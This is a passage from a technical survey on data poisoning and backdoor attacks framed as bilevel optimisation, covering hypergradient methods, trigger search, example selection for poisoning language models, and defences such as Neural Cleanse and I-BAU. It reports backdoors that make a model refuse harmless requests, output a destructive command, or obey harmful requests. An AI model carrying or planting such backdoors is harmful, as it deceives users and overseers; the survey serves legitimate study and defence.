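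The optimistic reading suits a model supplier, who can train several models and hand over the best. It overstates what a data poisoner can achieve, because the poisoner can't choose the victim's random seed. The pessimistic reading understates it, because a large network can fit its training data without learning the backdoor in ways that ordinary training would never find. An average over the victim's seeds best describes the poisoner's case. MetaPoison estimated such an average with its 24 surrogate models.

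In practice, the training algorithm determines which of the inner problem's solutions is reached. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) distinguishes a cold start, where the inner model is retrained from new weights after each outer update, from a warm start, where it continues from its previous weights. A warm start tends to reach solutions close to earlier ones. The victim of a poisoning attack often trains from a cold start, while attackers who alternate between updating a trigger and a surrogate mostly use a warm start. Their surrogate may therefore reach a different kind of solution from the victim's, which is another reason to restart surrogates from new weights, as BLTO does.

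An average over seeds also behaves differently from a single training run. For example, the training loss $(\theta^2-1)^2 + \delta\theta$ has two local minima for small $\delta$, near $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$, with a ridge between them. The global minimum jumps from the right one to the left one as $\delta$ rises through zero, but gradient descent with small steps converges to the minimum on the same side of the ridge as its starting point. If victim models start at random points spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, a slight rise in $\delta$ from zero moves both minima left by about $\delta/8$ and the ridge right by about $\delta/4$, so a few more models end up on the left. The average final $\theta$ is then about $-3\delta/8$, which changes without a jump.

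The derivative of a single run includes only the movement of the local minimum that run reaches. Averaging these derivatives over many runs gives $-1/8$, but the average over runs changes at a rate of $-3/8$. An attacker who averages hypergradients over surrogates can miss part of the poison's effect in the same way, though a one-parameter example is not enough to estimate how large the missing part is for real networks.

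A large network's minimisers may also form a continuous surface. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, study the optimistic reading in this case, assuming a bounded set of minimisers, the PL condition near them, and no stationary points besides the minimisers and strict local maxima. They prove that $\Phi_{\text{opt}}$ has a continuous gradient near a given $\delta$ if each nearby $\delta$ has a single minimiser that is best for the outer player. The implicit formula gives this gradient once the inverse Hessian is replaced by a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in the directions where the loss curves. The flat directions don't matter because the outer loss has no slope along the surface at the best minimiser. If two minimisers tie for best, $\Phi_{\text{opt}}$ can have a kink.

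Finding the best minimiser takes most of the computation. In Masiha and colleagues' guarantee, the number of gradient evaluations grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, and the exponent increases with the dimension of the surface. For a large network, that dimension could be in the millions, so the guarantee is of no practical use there. In their experiments on language models, they use a variant that needs less computation.

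### Worst-case hardness

Chen, Xu and Zhang prove that zero-respecting algorithms can fail to find a point with a small hypergradient even when $\Phi$ is smooth. These algorithms start at zero and change a coordinate only after some gradient has been non-zero there. Many published bilevel methods are zero-respecting, including unrolling and implicit differentiation. For any fixed number of steps, there is a problem on which no zero-respecting algorithm reaches a small hypergradient within that many steps.

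The inner loss in this problem is a strictly convex quadratic that doesn't involve the outer variable. It links each inner coordinate to the next in a chain, so each gradient step reaches at most one new coordinate. The outer loss depends only on the far half of the chain. Until the algorithm reaches that half, the outer gradient is zero and the outer variable stays at 0, where the true hypergradient is 1. The chain is always too long for the algorithm to reach it in the number of steps allowed. A method that solved the inner problem's linear equations directly would avoid this, so the theorem limits a class of algorithms and does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

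Bolte and colleagues prove hardness results that do not depend on the algorithm. The first concerns lower semicontinuous functions, which may jump but must take the lower value at a break. Any such function that is finite on a non-empty closed set and never minus infinity can be the $\Phi_{\text{opt}}$ of a bilevel problem with infinitely differentiable inner and outer losses. Smooth losses therefore guarantee almost nothing about the outer problem, and convexity helps little. Even if both losses are polynomial, the inner loss is convex and the inner choices form a suitable bounded convex set, $\Phi_{\text{opt}}$ can still be any lower semicontinuous function that is built from polynomial equations and inequalities and is bounded on bounded sets.

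They also prove that, given two polynomials of degree at most five, with each inner variable confined to an interval, deciding whether the best outer value is below a given number is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is one level above NP, and most complexity theorists believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some whole number in a given range differs from the sum of every subset of a given list. For the list 1, 2, 5 and the range 3 to 4, the answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 4. The outer player proposes a number and the inner player looks for a subset that adds up to it, so checking even one proposal can require a hard search.

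Training losses on photographs are not designed to encode such puzzles, and an attacker doesn't have to solve the general problem to find a trigger that works. In BadNets, a single bright pixel worked on almost every digit, and the attack involved no outer problem. The hardness of bilevel optimisation therefore doesn't protect against backdoors.

### Conditions that make the problem tractable

The PL condition on the training loss does not by itself make $\Phi$ differentiable. Chen, Xu and Zhang give an example with inner loss $\tfrac12\theta_2^2$ and outer loss $\delta\theta_1$, where both parameters lie between 0 and 1. The inner loss does not depend on $\theta_1$, so under the optimistic reading $\Phi(\delta) = \min(\delta, 0)$, which is not differentiable at zero.

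Following earlier work by Kwon and colleagues, they therefore assume that $\mathcal{L} + \sigma F$ satisfies the PL condition in $\theta$, with the same $\mu$, for every $\sigma$ from zero up to some positive threshold. They also assume bounds on how fast the outer loss can change with $\theta$, and on how fast the gradients and most of the second derivatives can change. Under these assumptions, $\Phi$ is smooth, and the F²BA method finds a point where the hypergradient's norm is less than $\epsilon$ in roughly $\kappa^4\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the largest of those bounds divided by $\mu$.

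F²BA needs no second derivatives. It trains one copy of the model on $\mathcal{L}$ and another on $\mathcal{L} + \sigma F$ with a small $\sigma$, giving parameters $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\sigma$, and estimates the hypergradient as

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\delta}(\theta_\sigma,\delta) + \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}(\theta_\sigma,\delta) - \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}(\theta_0,\delta)\right]$$

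In the earlier one-parameter example with a hypergradient of $-0.9$, this gives about $-0.852$ for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $-0.895$ for $\sigma = 0.01$. For a poisoning attack, the theorem would require the PL condition to hold even when the model trains partly on the attacker's goal. The condition must also hold at $\sigma = 0$, and the earlier argument about swapping hidden units rules that out for smooth networks with a weight penalty.

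Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, relax strong convexity differently, by replacing the term $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$ in the definition with $\frac{\mu}{p}\|\theta'-\theta\|^p$ for some $p \ge 2$. This allows the loss to be flatter at its minimum. In one of their examples, $p = 4$, the inner loss is $\tfrac14\theta^4 - \theta\sin\delta$, and the outer loss is $\theta^3$. The inner solution is the cube root of $\sin\delta$, whose slope is infinite at $\delta = 0$, but the outer loss at that solution is $\Phi(\delta) = \sin\delta$, which is smooth.

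The example works because the outer loss is flat in the same place as the inner one. If the outer loss were $\theta$, $\Phi$ would have an infinite slope at zero. The theorem therefore requires the outer loss and the inner gradient to vary smoothly with $\theta^{p-1}$, along with other smoothness and noise conditions. The number of evaluations, including products with second derivatives, is then roughly $\epsilon^{-(5p-6)}$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this number by 16 when $p = 2$ and by more than 16,000 when $p = 4$. A uniformly convex loss still has only one minimiser, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks either.

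### The cost in the easiest case

Bilevel problems can require a lot of computation even when the inner problem is strongly convex. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Ji, 2026), first posted in November 2025, proves that zero-respecting methods that use only gradients need at least on the order of $\kappa^{3/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ evaluations on some smooth problems. Another group reached a similar conclusion the same month, and the merged paper, *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Ji and Zhang, 2025), raises the bound to $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-2}$. In both bounds, $\kappa$ depends only on the inner problem and is the ratio of its smoothness limit to $\mu$.

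Gradients from random batches of data are noisy, which makes the problem harder. For this case, Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) assume unbiased gradients with bounded variance and prove a lower bound for every gradient-only method, zero-respecting or not. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The condition number $\bar\kappa$ covers both levels and is at least $\kappa$.

| Problem | Lower bound | Best known gradient-only method |
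|---|---|---|
| Min-max, exact gradients | $\kappa^{1/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{1/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Bilevel, quadratic inner loss, exact gradients | $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Bilevel, strongly convex inner loss, exact gradients | $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\bar\kappa^{7/2}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Bilevel, strongly convex inner loss, noisy gradients | $\kappa^{8}\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\bar\kappa^{11}\epsilon^{-6}$ |

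With $\kappa = 100$ and exact gradients, the worst bilevel problem needs about 10,000 times as many evaluations as the worst min-max problem, ignoring constants. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of evaluations by 4 with exact gradients and by 64 with noisy ones. Methods that also use second derivatives can reduce the factor of 64 to 16.

These figures do not predict how long the published trigger attacks take. Most of those attacks drop the response term, so they are not designed to reach a point where the hypergradient is small, and they usually stop after a fixed number of updates.

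## Gradients through whole training runs, and search without gradients

Most recent trigger attacks drop the response term, usually to save computation. In March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues showed how to compute exact hypergradients through the full training of models with up to two billion parameters. They also found that, for ordinary training procedures, the exact hypergradient generally doesn't help optimisation. Other researchers use no derivatives at all. They train a model for each candidate attack and measure how well the attack works.

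### Recomputing the history of training

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, is a form of unrolling that saves only some of the training states and recomputes the rest. It does this repeatedly, with a number $k$ that the user chooses:

1. Train the model once and save $k$ evenly spaced states, which divide the run into $k$ segments.
2. Rerun the last segment from its saved state, saving $k$ states within it.
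3. Keep subdividing until a segment has only $k$ steps, so that all its states fit in memory. Differentiate backwards through them, delete them and move to the segment before.

A rerun reproduces the original states only if training is deterministic, so the user has to fix the order of the data, the image crops and every other source of randomness.

For $T$ training steps, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 10,000 steps and $k = 10$, that means about 40 states and five training runs. Saving states at only one level would take about 100 states and two runs.

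These figures exclude the computation needed for differentiation. An ordinary training step contains a backward pass, and REPLAY must differentiate through it, which takes two to three times as many operations. The published implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training has no equivalent for this calculation.

Even so, REPLAY takes far less compute than estimating each slope separately. In the poisoning test below, the attacker could alter 1,000 small colour images, or about three million pixel values. Estimating each slope by changing one value and retraining would take about three million training runs. REPLAY computes all the slopes with an amount of compute comparable to a handful of runs.

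### Why an exact gradient can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the hypergradients generally didn't help improve the outer loss, and many were infinite. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen similar problems in 2015 with a small network and a large step size. These problems occur because the trained model changes too sharply when the data change.

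A one-variable example shows how a correct derivative can mislead. Let the outer loss after training be

$$\Phi(\delta) = \tfrac12\delta^2 + 0.01\sin(1000\,\delta)$$

The second term never changes the loss by more than 0.01, so the overall shape is a bowl with its minimum near zero. The derivative is $\delta + 10\cos(1000\,\delta)$. Near $\delta = 1$ the bowl has a slope of 1, but the exact derivative swings between about $-9$ and $+11$ each time $\delta$ moves by 0.006. Gradient descent with very small steps would stop at the nearest local minimum, and with larger steps it would jump around almost at random.

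Optimisation theory describes this with a smoothness constant $\beta$, which limits how fast the gradient can change. If a function is $\beta$-smooth, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ always lowers it unless the gradient is already zero. In the example, $\beta$ is about 10,000, so this step size is only about 0.0001.

### Metasmoothness

Nobody can check the gradient at every possible perturbation of a training set, so Engstrom and colleagues use a test that needs three training runs. They choose a direction $v$ in which to perturb the data and a small distance $h$, train at $\delta$, $\delta+hv$ and $\delta+2hv$, and compare the two slopes:

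$$\Delta(\delta) = \frac{\Phi(\delta+hv)-\Phi(\delta)}{h}, \qquad S = \left|\frac{\Delta(\delta+hv)-\Delta(\delta)}{h}\right|$$

A small $S$ means that the slope hardly changed, so the training procedure is metasmooth at that point and in that direction. The raw value is hard to interpret, though, and it depends on the choice of outer loss. In practice they compare the trained parameters instead. If the three runs give parameters $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $d_j$ is the distance between the first and last values of parameter $j$, the score is

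$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_i d_i}\;\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{1,j}-\theta_{0,j}\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\theta_{2,j}-\theta_{1,j}\big)$$

Each parameter contributes $+1$ if it moved in the same direction both times and $-1$ if it reversed direction, weighted by the distance between its first and last values. Suppose one parameter takes the values 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and another takes 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights are 0.6 and 0.1, and the score is $(0.6-0.1)/0.7$, or about 0.71.

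The score lies between $-1$ and $1$, and higher is smoother. A completely erratic training procedure should score about 0 because of the weighting. If the three values of a parameter were unrelated random draws, its second change would reverse the first two times in three, but those cases have smaller weights, so the contributions cancel on average.

Standard training procedures were not metasmooth on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network and perturbations to 1,000 training images. Wider networks and larger batches made training smoother. It was also crucial to scale down the network's final outputs and to place batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs) before each nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Although the metasmoothness score is measured at only one point and in one direction, it strongly predicted how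 far hypergradients could move the validation loss.

### From 92% to 78%

Engstrom and colleagues then used a smooth training procedure to test an indiscriminate poisoning attack, which tries to lower accuracy on all images. The attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The altered images needed only valid pixel values, so they did not have to resemble the originals, and the attacker could also change their labels. For each update to the altered images, a new network was trained from new random weights on reshuffled data, whereas MetaPoison had averaged over 24 networks at once.

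Accuracy on test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on unaltered data. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. Its inventors had reported larger drops, but they did not require valid pixel values.

Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning than simple models. In this comparison, at a fixed budget of 2.5%, a deep network loses almost nothing under one attack and 14 points under another, so at least some of the apparent resilience came from weak attacks.

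A real attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth training procedure. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisoned images into the training set of a corresponding standard network, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage transferred to it, even though its own hypergradients would probably have been a poor guide for choosing the poison.

The attack plants no backdoor, but REPLAY can differentiate any smooth measure of a trained model, including the loss on triggered images, so the computation is no longer the obstacle it was for Souri and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues call their setting strictly harder than a backdoor attack. That is debatable, because a backdoor attacker has to preserve clean accuracy, which Engstrom and colleagues try to destroy, and in attacks like *Sleeper Agent* must also keep every altered image close to the original. The paper has no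 experiment on triggers, so it leaves open whether an exact response term would produce a better backdoor than the first-order approximation does.

### How much an exact derivative predicts

There is better evidence on the more basic question of whether the derivative at one training set gives any reliable information about the model that a slightly different training set would produce. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to compute exact influence functions for neural networks, where Koh and Liang had needed approximations. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

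These results require a smooth training procedure and a comparison that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction into a part that better methods can remove and a part caused by randomness in training. Fixing the random choices removes the second part. A data poisoner doesn't know the victim's random choices, so their predictions still have the error from randomness even if they compute the derivative exactly.

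Data optimised this way for one model can still work on others. *Canaries* are examples that an auditor plants in a training set to measure how much the trained model reveals about its data. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that canaries optimised on a small network with ordinary training also beat standard canaries on larger networks whose training was designed to protect privacy.

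The amount of computation is a bigger problem for someone investigating a model than for someone attacking it. An attacker's outer loss, averaged over many images, is one number and needs one backward pass through training, but an analyst who wants to trace a hundred separate predictions needs a hundred passes. One pass can trace any weighted sum of predictions, so Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, choose a small number of informative sums and estimate the individual influences from those. On a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters, their estimates were better than those of alternative methods using the same amount of computation.

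### A cheaper inverse Hessian

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) returned to the implicit formula in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*. The formula needs the inverse Hessian of the training loss but no record of the training steps. Many methods for large networks replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single step and ignores how sharply the loss curves in different directions.

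KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is a compromise from 2015. It treats each layer of the network separately. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, it builds one small matrix $A$ from the layer's inputs and another, $B$, from the gradients at its outputs, and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian by their Kronecker product, $B \otimes A$. The inverse of such a product is the product of the two inverses, so applying it to a vector, arranged as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the weights, gives

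$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $B$ have a million each. But KFAC ignores curvature that links different layers, and it replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. It also keeps the formula's assumption that training has reached a minimum.

To check accuracy, Liao and colleagues used linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples. The error in the inverse was under 1% for KFAC, 8% for ten steps of a standard iterative solver, and 49% for the identity matrix. This flatters KFAC, because for linear regression its factorisation is exact. The tests on networks are more informative. In one of them, the attacker poisoned 3% of the training data to lower overall accuracy, and Liao and colleagues changed only the part of an existing attack that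 handled the Hessian:

| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | Drop, original attack | Drop, with KFAC | Time, original and KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.3% | 2.8 points | 5.4 points | 0.7 and 0.4 hours |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 98.0% | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 7.3 and 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | 21.5 and 6.2 hours |

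The attack became stronger and faster, but the drops are small, and the last network already misclassified more than a third of its test images. Like the attack of Engstrom and colleagues, this one plants no backdoor.

KFAC also made the calculation practical for BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, where Liao and colleagues used it to reduce the effect of mislabelled training examples. But even with a better hypergradient, the bilevel method was not always the best choice. In another test, which altered a whole dataset so that networks trained on it would fail on ordinary images, the KFAC method took 3.8 hours and cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92% to 42%. A simpler method with no bilevel calculation cut it to 33% in under half an hour.

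### Differentiating with respect to text

Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts, so an attacker or researcher cannot directly follow a gradient in text. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead differentiate a chosen property of the trained model with respect to each text's weight in the training loss, using the method of Engstrom and colleagues. The result estimates how much each text helps or harms that property. A second model, which writes the texts, then learns to produce more of the helpful kind.

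In one experiment, the writing model only paraphrased Wikipedia articles. After GPT-2, an older language model, trained on these paraphrases for 96 steps, the signs of the changes in one corner of its output weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The paper reports that texts optimised for a simpler pattern still looked like normal paraphrases.

The calculation failed in these experiments when the inner training was a single step of plain gradient descent. In that case, the derivative reduces to the product of two gradients, one from the training text and one from the goal. Gradient matching relies on a very similar quantity. The calculation worked when the inner training used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps according to its past gradients, and for the weight patterns it worked better with many steps than with one. Thrush and colleagues prove that their reward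 approximates the ideal one, but the theorem covers plain gradient descent, so it doesn't explain why the calculation worked with Adam.

The QR code is a pattern in the weights, not a behaviour, and Thrush and colleagues mention data poisoning as a risk but do not test it. Infusion, an attack that needs less computation, uses influence functions to decide how to alter training examples, but its results are weaker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that it changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on transformers and language models faded as training went on.

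### Evolving a trigger

A search that only trains models and measures the results needs no derivatives, so the training procedure doesn't have to be smooth. *LADDER*, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025, describes how a data poisoner who changes labels can use such a search to find a trigger. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate triggers, creates new ones by mixing and randomly changing the old ones, and discards the worst. To score a candidate, the attacker adds it to some training data, briefly retrains a surrogate model on that data and measures the loss.

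The search scores each trigger after retraining, so the score includes the trigger's effect on what the model learns, which first-order methods leave out. In the earlier example with two patterns, a search that scored each mixture on a retrained model would rank the mixtures correctly. *LADDER* approximates this by briefly retraining a surrogate that starts from a model trained on clean data.

The approach is feasible because *LADDER*'s triggers are simple. Each one changes a few frequency components of the image, so a few dozen numbers describe it completely. The default search scores 210 candidates. Random variation would make no useful progress on the three million pixel values in Engstrom and colleagues' test.

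Liu and colleagues want a trigger that is effective, faint and robust to ordinary image processing such as compression. Most attacks optimise a fixed weighted sum of such goals. *LADDER* instead ranks one trigger above another if the first is at least as good on every goal and better on one. For example, a trigger with 99% success and a size of 0.3 beats one with 98% and 0.4. A trigger with 95% and 0.2 is less effective than the first but fainter, so neither beats the other, and the search can keep both and leave the choice until later.

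*LADDER* gives two reasons for avoiding gradients. The first is that a data poisoner can't see the victim's model. This reason is not decisive, because BLTO and COMBAT take gradients from a surrogate model, and *LADDER* needs a surrogate too. The second is that weighted sums of objectives are unstable. In its CIFAR-10 test with gradient descent, the trigger's size and success rate changed abruptly over a narrow range of weights and varied widely between runs at the same weight. But the test optimised the trigger for a fixed model and only then trained the model, an order that *PASTA* argues against. Methods that alternate between the two in small steps might have been more stable.

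*LADDER* succeeded more than 99% of the time on five image datasets, even though the surrogate and the victim always had different architectures. Success rates alone don't justify the search, because the hand-designed WaNet trigger also exceeded 99% on all five. *LADDER*'s triggers were mostly fainter than those of the other attacks. The paper claims a lead of 50 percentage points in robustness to image processing, but the average it compares against includes three deliberately altered versions of *LADDER*. *LADDER* led the five rival attacks by about 37 points on average, and the best of them by 17.

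### The same attack with different examples

None of these methods address which examples a poisoner of language models should choose to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied how much this choice matters. They finetuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to plant three backdoors. In the first, a date in the prompt made the model refuse harmless requests. In the second, the same date made it answer with a destructive computer command. In the third, a passphrase made it agree to harmful requests.

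Researchers normally pick the examples to poison at random and report the attack success rate. Muhamed and colleagues varied only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% across the three backdoors. The table gives results from a smaller version of the tests, with two to five poisoned examples.

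| Backdoor | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Best set found by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4% | 39% | 78% |
| Destructive command | 39% | 76% | 97% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 74% |

For the refusal backdoor, 82% of random sets never worked, so someone who tried a few would probably conclude that four poisoned examples were harmless.

This is a bilevel problem with a discrete outer variable, the kind that Mei and Zhu left for later work in 2015. With 900 candidates and nine places there are about $10^{21}$ possible sets, so nobody can try them all. An obvious shortcut is to estimate each example's influence on the attack and take the highest scorers. To show what this assumes, Muhamed and colleagues split the success of a set $S$ into a baseline $r_0$, a separate effect $e_i$ for each example, an adjustment $m_{ij}$ for each pair, and further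 adjustments for larger groups:

$$\text{success}(S) = r_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} m_{ij} + \text{adjustments for larger groups}$$

Scoring examples one by one counts their separate effects but ignores interactions between them. Two examples are redundant if $m_{ij}$ is negative, meaning that together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, and complementary if it is positive.

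The dropped terms were large. On the refusal backdoor, the four examples that worked best individually gave 49% attack success together, while a set built by testing combinations gave 76%. Four copies of the single best example gave 0%. If the effects were additive, the four copies would have done at least as well as any other set.

Another sequence in the same paper is weaker evidence that examples interact. As the set built from combinations grew from two examples to three and then four, its success rate rose from 0% to 33% and then 76%. The success rate counts only responses that contain the target text, so a steady underlying improvement could produce this jump even if the examples didn't interact.

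The one-by-one method did worse when it chose from more candidates. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 examples to 50,000 on a smaller language model, the best influence scores inevitably rose, but attack success fell from 36% to 16%. The larger pool contained more examples whose scores overstated their effect, and the method selected them.

Ilyas and Engstrom also add up the influences of separate examples, and their predictions are near-perfect, but they were predicting the effect of removing random sets of ordinary data from a smooth training run, which changes the model only slightly. The effect of a handful of examples that together create a new behaviour is much harder to approximate linearly. Muhamed and colleagues point out that a more exact influence function would improve the individual scores but could not capture the interactions between examples.

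### What random tests miss

The choice of examples mattered more in some settings than in others. In a simulated online shop, where the backdoor made an AI agent buy a particular product, the best of 750 random sets already succeeded 84% of the time, and searching raised this only to 91%. On Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Muhamed and colleagues could access only through its finetuning service, the average random set succeeded 16% of the time and the best one they found 72%. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B also worked on some other models, beating the best of ten random sets on six of nine models for two of the backdoors and on four of nine for the third.

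An average over random sets of poisoned examples describes an attacker who doesn't choose among them, and it can be far below what the same number of well-chosen examples could achieve. Muhamed and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about a model's vulnerability should state how much searching the attacker can afford. They estimate that a search like theirs costs roughly $75 to $150 in computing. Their experiments covered only finetuning, with the trigger fixed in advance, and did not test active defences.

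Chance in training can also hide a backdoor. In their main tests, Muhamed and colleagues computed every training step from all the data, which makes the results repeatable. When they doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples the same, attack success fell to 0% in these tests, but some runs with ordinary training on small random batches of the same data still reached 71%. A defender who ran only the repeatable version would have wrongly concluded that the extra clean data had stopped the attack.

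## Defences and independent tests, 2019 to 2026

In LIRA, the attacker periodically holds the classifier fixed and searches for a small change to the input that produces the target label. A defender who receives a suspicious model can run much the same search, but without knowing the target label or whether the model has a backdoor.

### Looking for an unusually small trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), run the search once for every class. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern $p$, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image:

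$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each class $y$, the defender uses a set of clean images to solve

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The second term measures the trigger's size as the sum of the mask's values. The search adjusts $\lambda$ during optimisation so that the trigger still sends over 99% of the images to class $y$. Because the model stays fixed, this is a single-level problem.

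Making a model without a backdoor classify every image as a stop sign should require painting over a lot of each image. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a change no larger than the attacker's trigger is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the size of the trigger needed for each class. A class's anomaly index is the absolute difference between its trigger size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such differences. They flag a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

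Suppose the ten classes of a model need triggers of size 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69, and the median distance from that value is 6.5. The first class has an index of $57/(1.4826\times 6.5)$, or about 5.9, and no other class has an index above 1.2.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on six backdoored models, four with BadNets-style patches and two with triggers that an earlier attack had optimised to activate particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also flagged some innocent classes, including 23 in a face recognition model with 1,283 people. This is not surprising, because a threshold of 2 would flag about 2% of classes by chance if trigger sizes followed a bell curve.

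For the patches, the search recovered a pattern close to the original trigger, in the same place. For the two optimised triggers, it found different patterns elsewhere in the image that were less than a sixth of the original triggers' size and activated the backdoor just as well. A defender can therefore find a working trigger without finding the attacker's. The defender can then repair the model by adding the recovered trigger to clean images and retraining the model to label them correctly.

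The method assumes that most classes are not targets, because otherwise a small trigger would not stand out. It did not flag the target class in any published test on *Sleeper Agent*.

### Local optima and natural triggers

Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), studied why this search often returns a trigger much larger than necessary. They attribute this to multiplying the mask by the pattern. The small LIRA example got stuck for a similar reason.

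For example, the search can get stuck on a single pixel with the loss $(1-mp)^2 + 0.5m$, where $m$ and $p$ lie between 0 and 1. The lowest loss is about 0.44, at $p = 1$ and $m = 0.75$. If the search reaches $m = 0$ and $p = 0.2$, where the loss is 1, it stays there. Changing $p$ has no effect while $m$ is zero, and raising $m$ slightly increases the penalty $0.5m$ by more than it reduces $(1-mp)^2$.

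Tao and colleagues removed the mask used in Neural Cleanse and optimised the change to each pixel directly. In one test, they looked for a pattern that would make an ordinary ImageNet model classify sea turtles as kangaroos. The pattern from Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of new images, while theirs changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%.

A small trigger is not proof of poisoning, since nobody had planted a backdoor in that model. *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that no one had poisoned. For the aeroplane class of CIFAR-10, the recovered trigger looked like an aeroplane. The paper suggests testing the recovered trigger on the model before and after a repair, since a trigger that exploits a planted backdoor should stop working after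 the repair. The COMBAT tests compared poisoned and unpoisoned networks for the same purpose.

### Why gradients find so many backdoors

Despite these problems, trigger inversion (reconstructing a trigger from a model) has a good record. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that inversion methods won nine of eleven rounds of TrojAI, a competition to detect models with backdoors.

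Zhu and colleagues attribute this success to the backdoors' tolerance of noise. They measured the smallest change to a trigger that stops it from working. When this change is large, many variations of the trigger also activate the backdoor, and the loss slopes gently down towards them from a wide region. Gradient descent is then likely to find one of them from an arbitrary starting point. If only the exact trigger worked, the slope would be steep and narrow, and the search could easily step over the trigger.

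They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, including LIRA, training ten clean and ten poisoned models for each. Neural Cleanse was better at telling the two groups apart when the triggers tolerated more noise, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection performance between attacks ($r^2 = 0.60$). With only ten attacks, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues also show that a backdoor can work well without this tolerance, so failing to find a small trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean.

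### I-BAU: search and repair in one problem

Neural Cleanse finishes the search before any repair begins. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two steps in a method called I-BAU. Given a poisoned model and $n$ clean images, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

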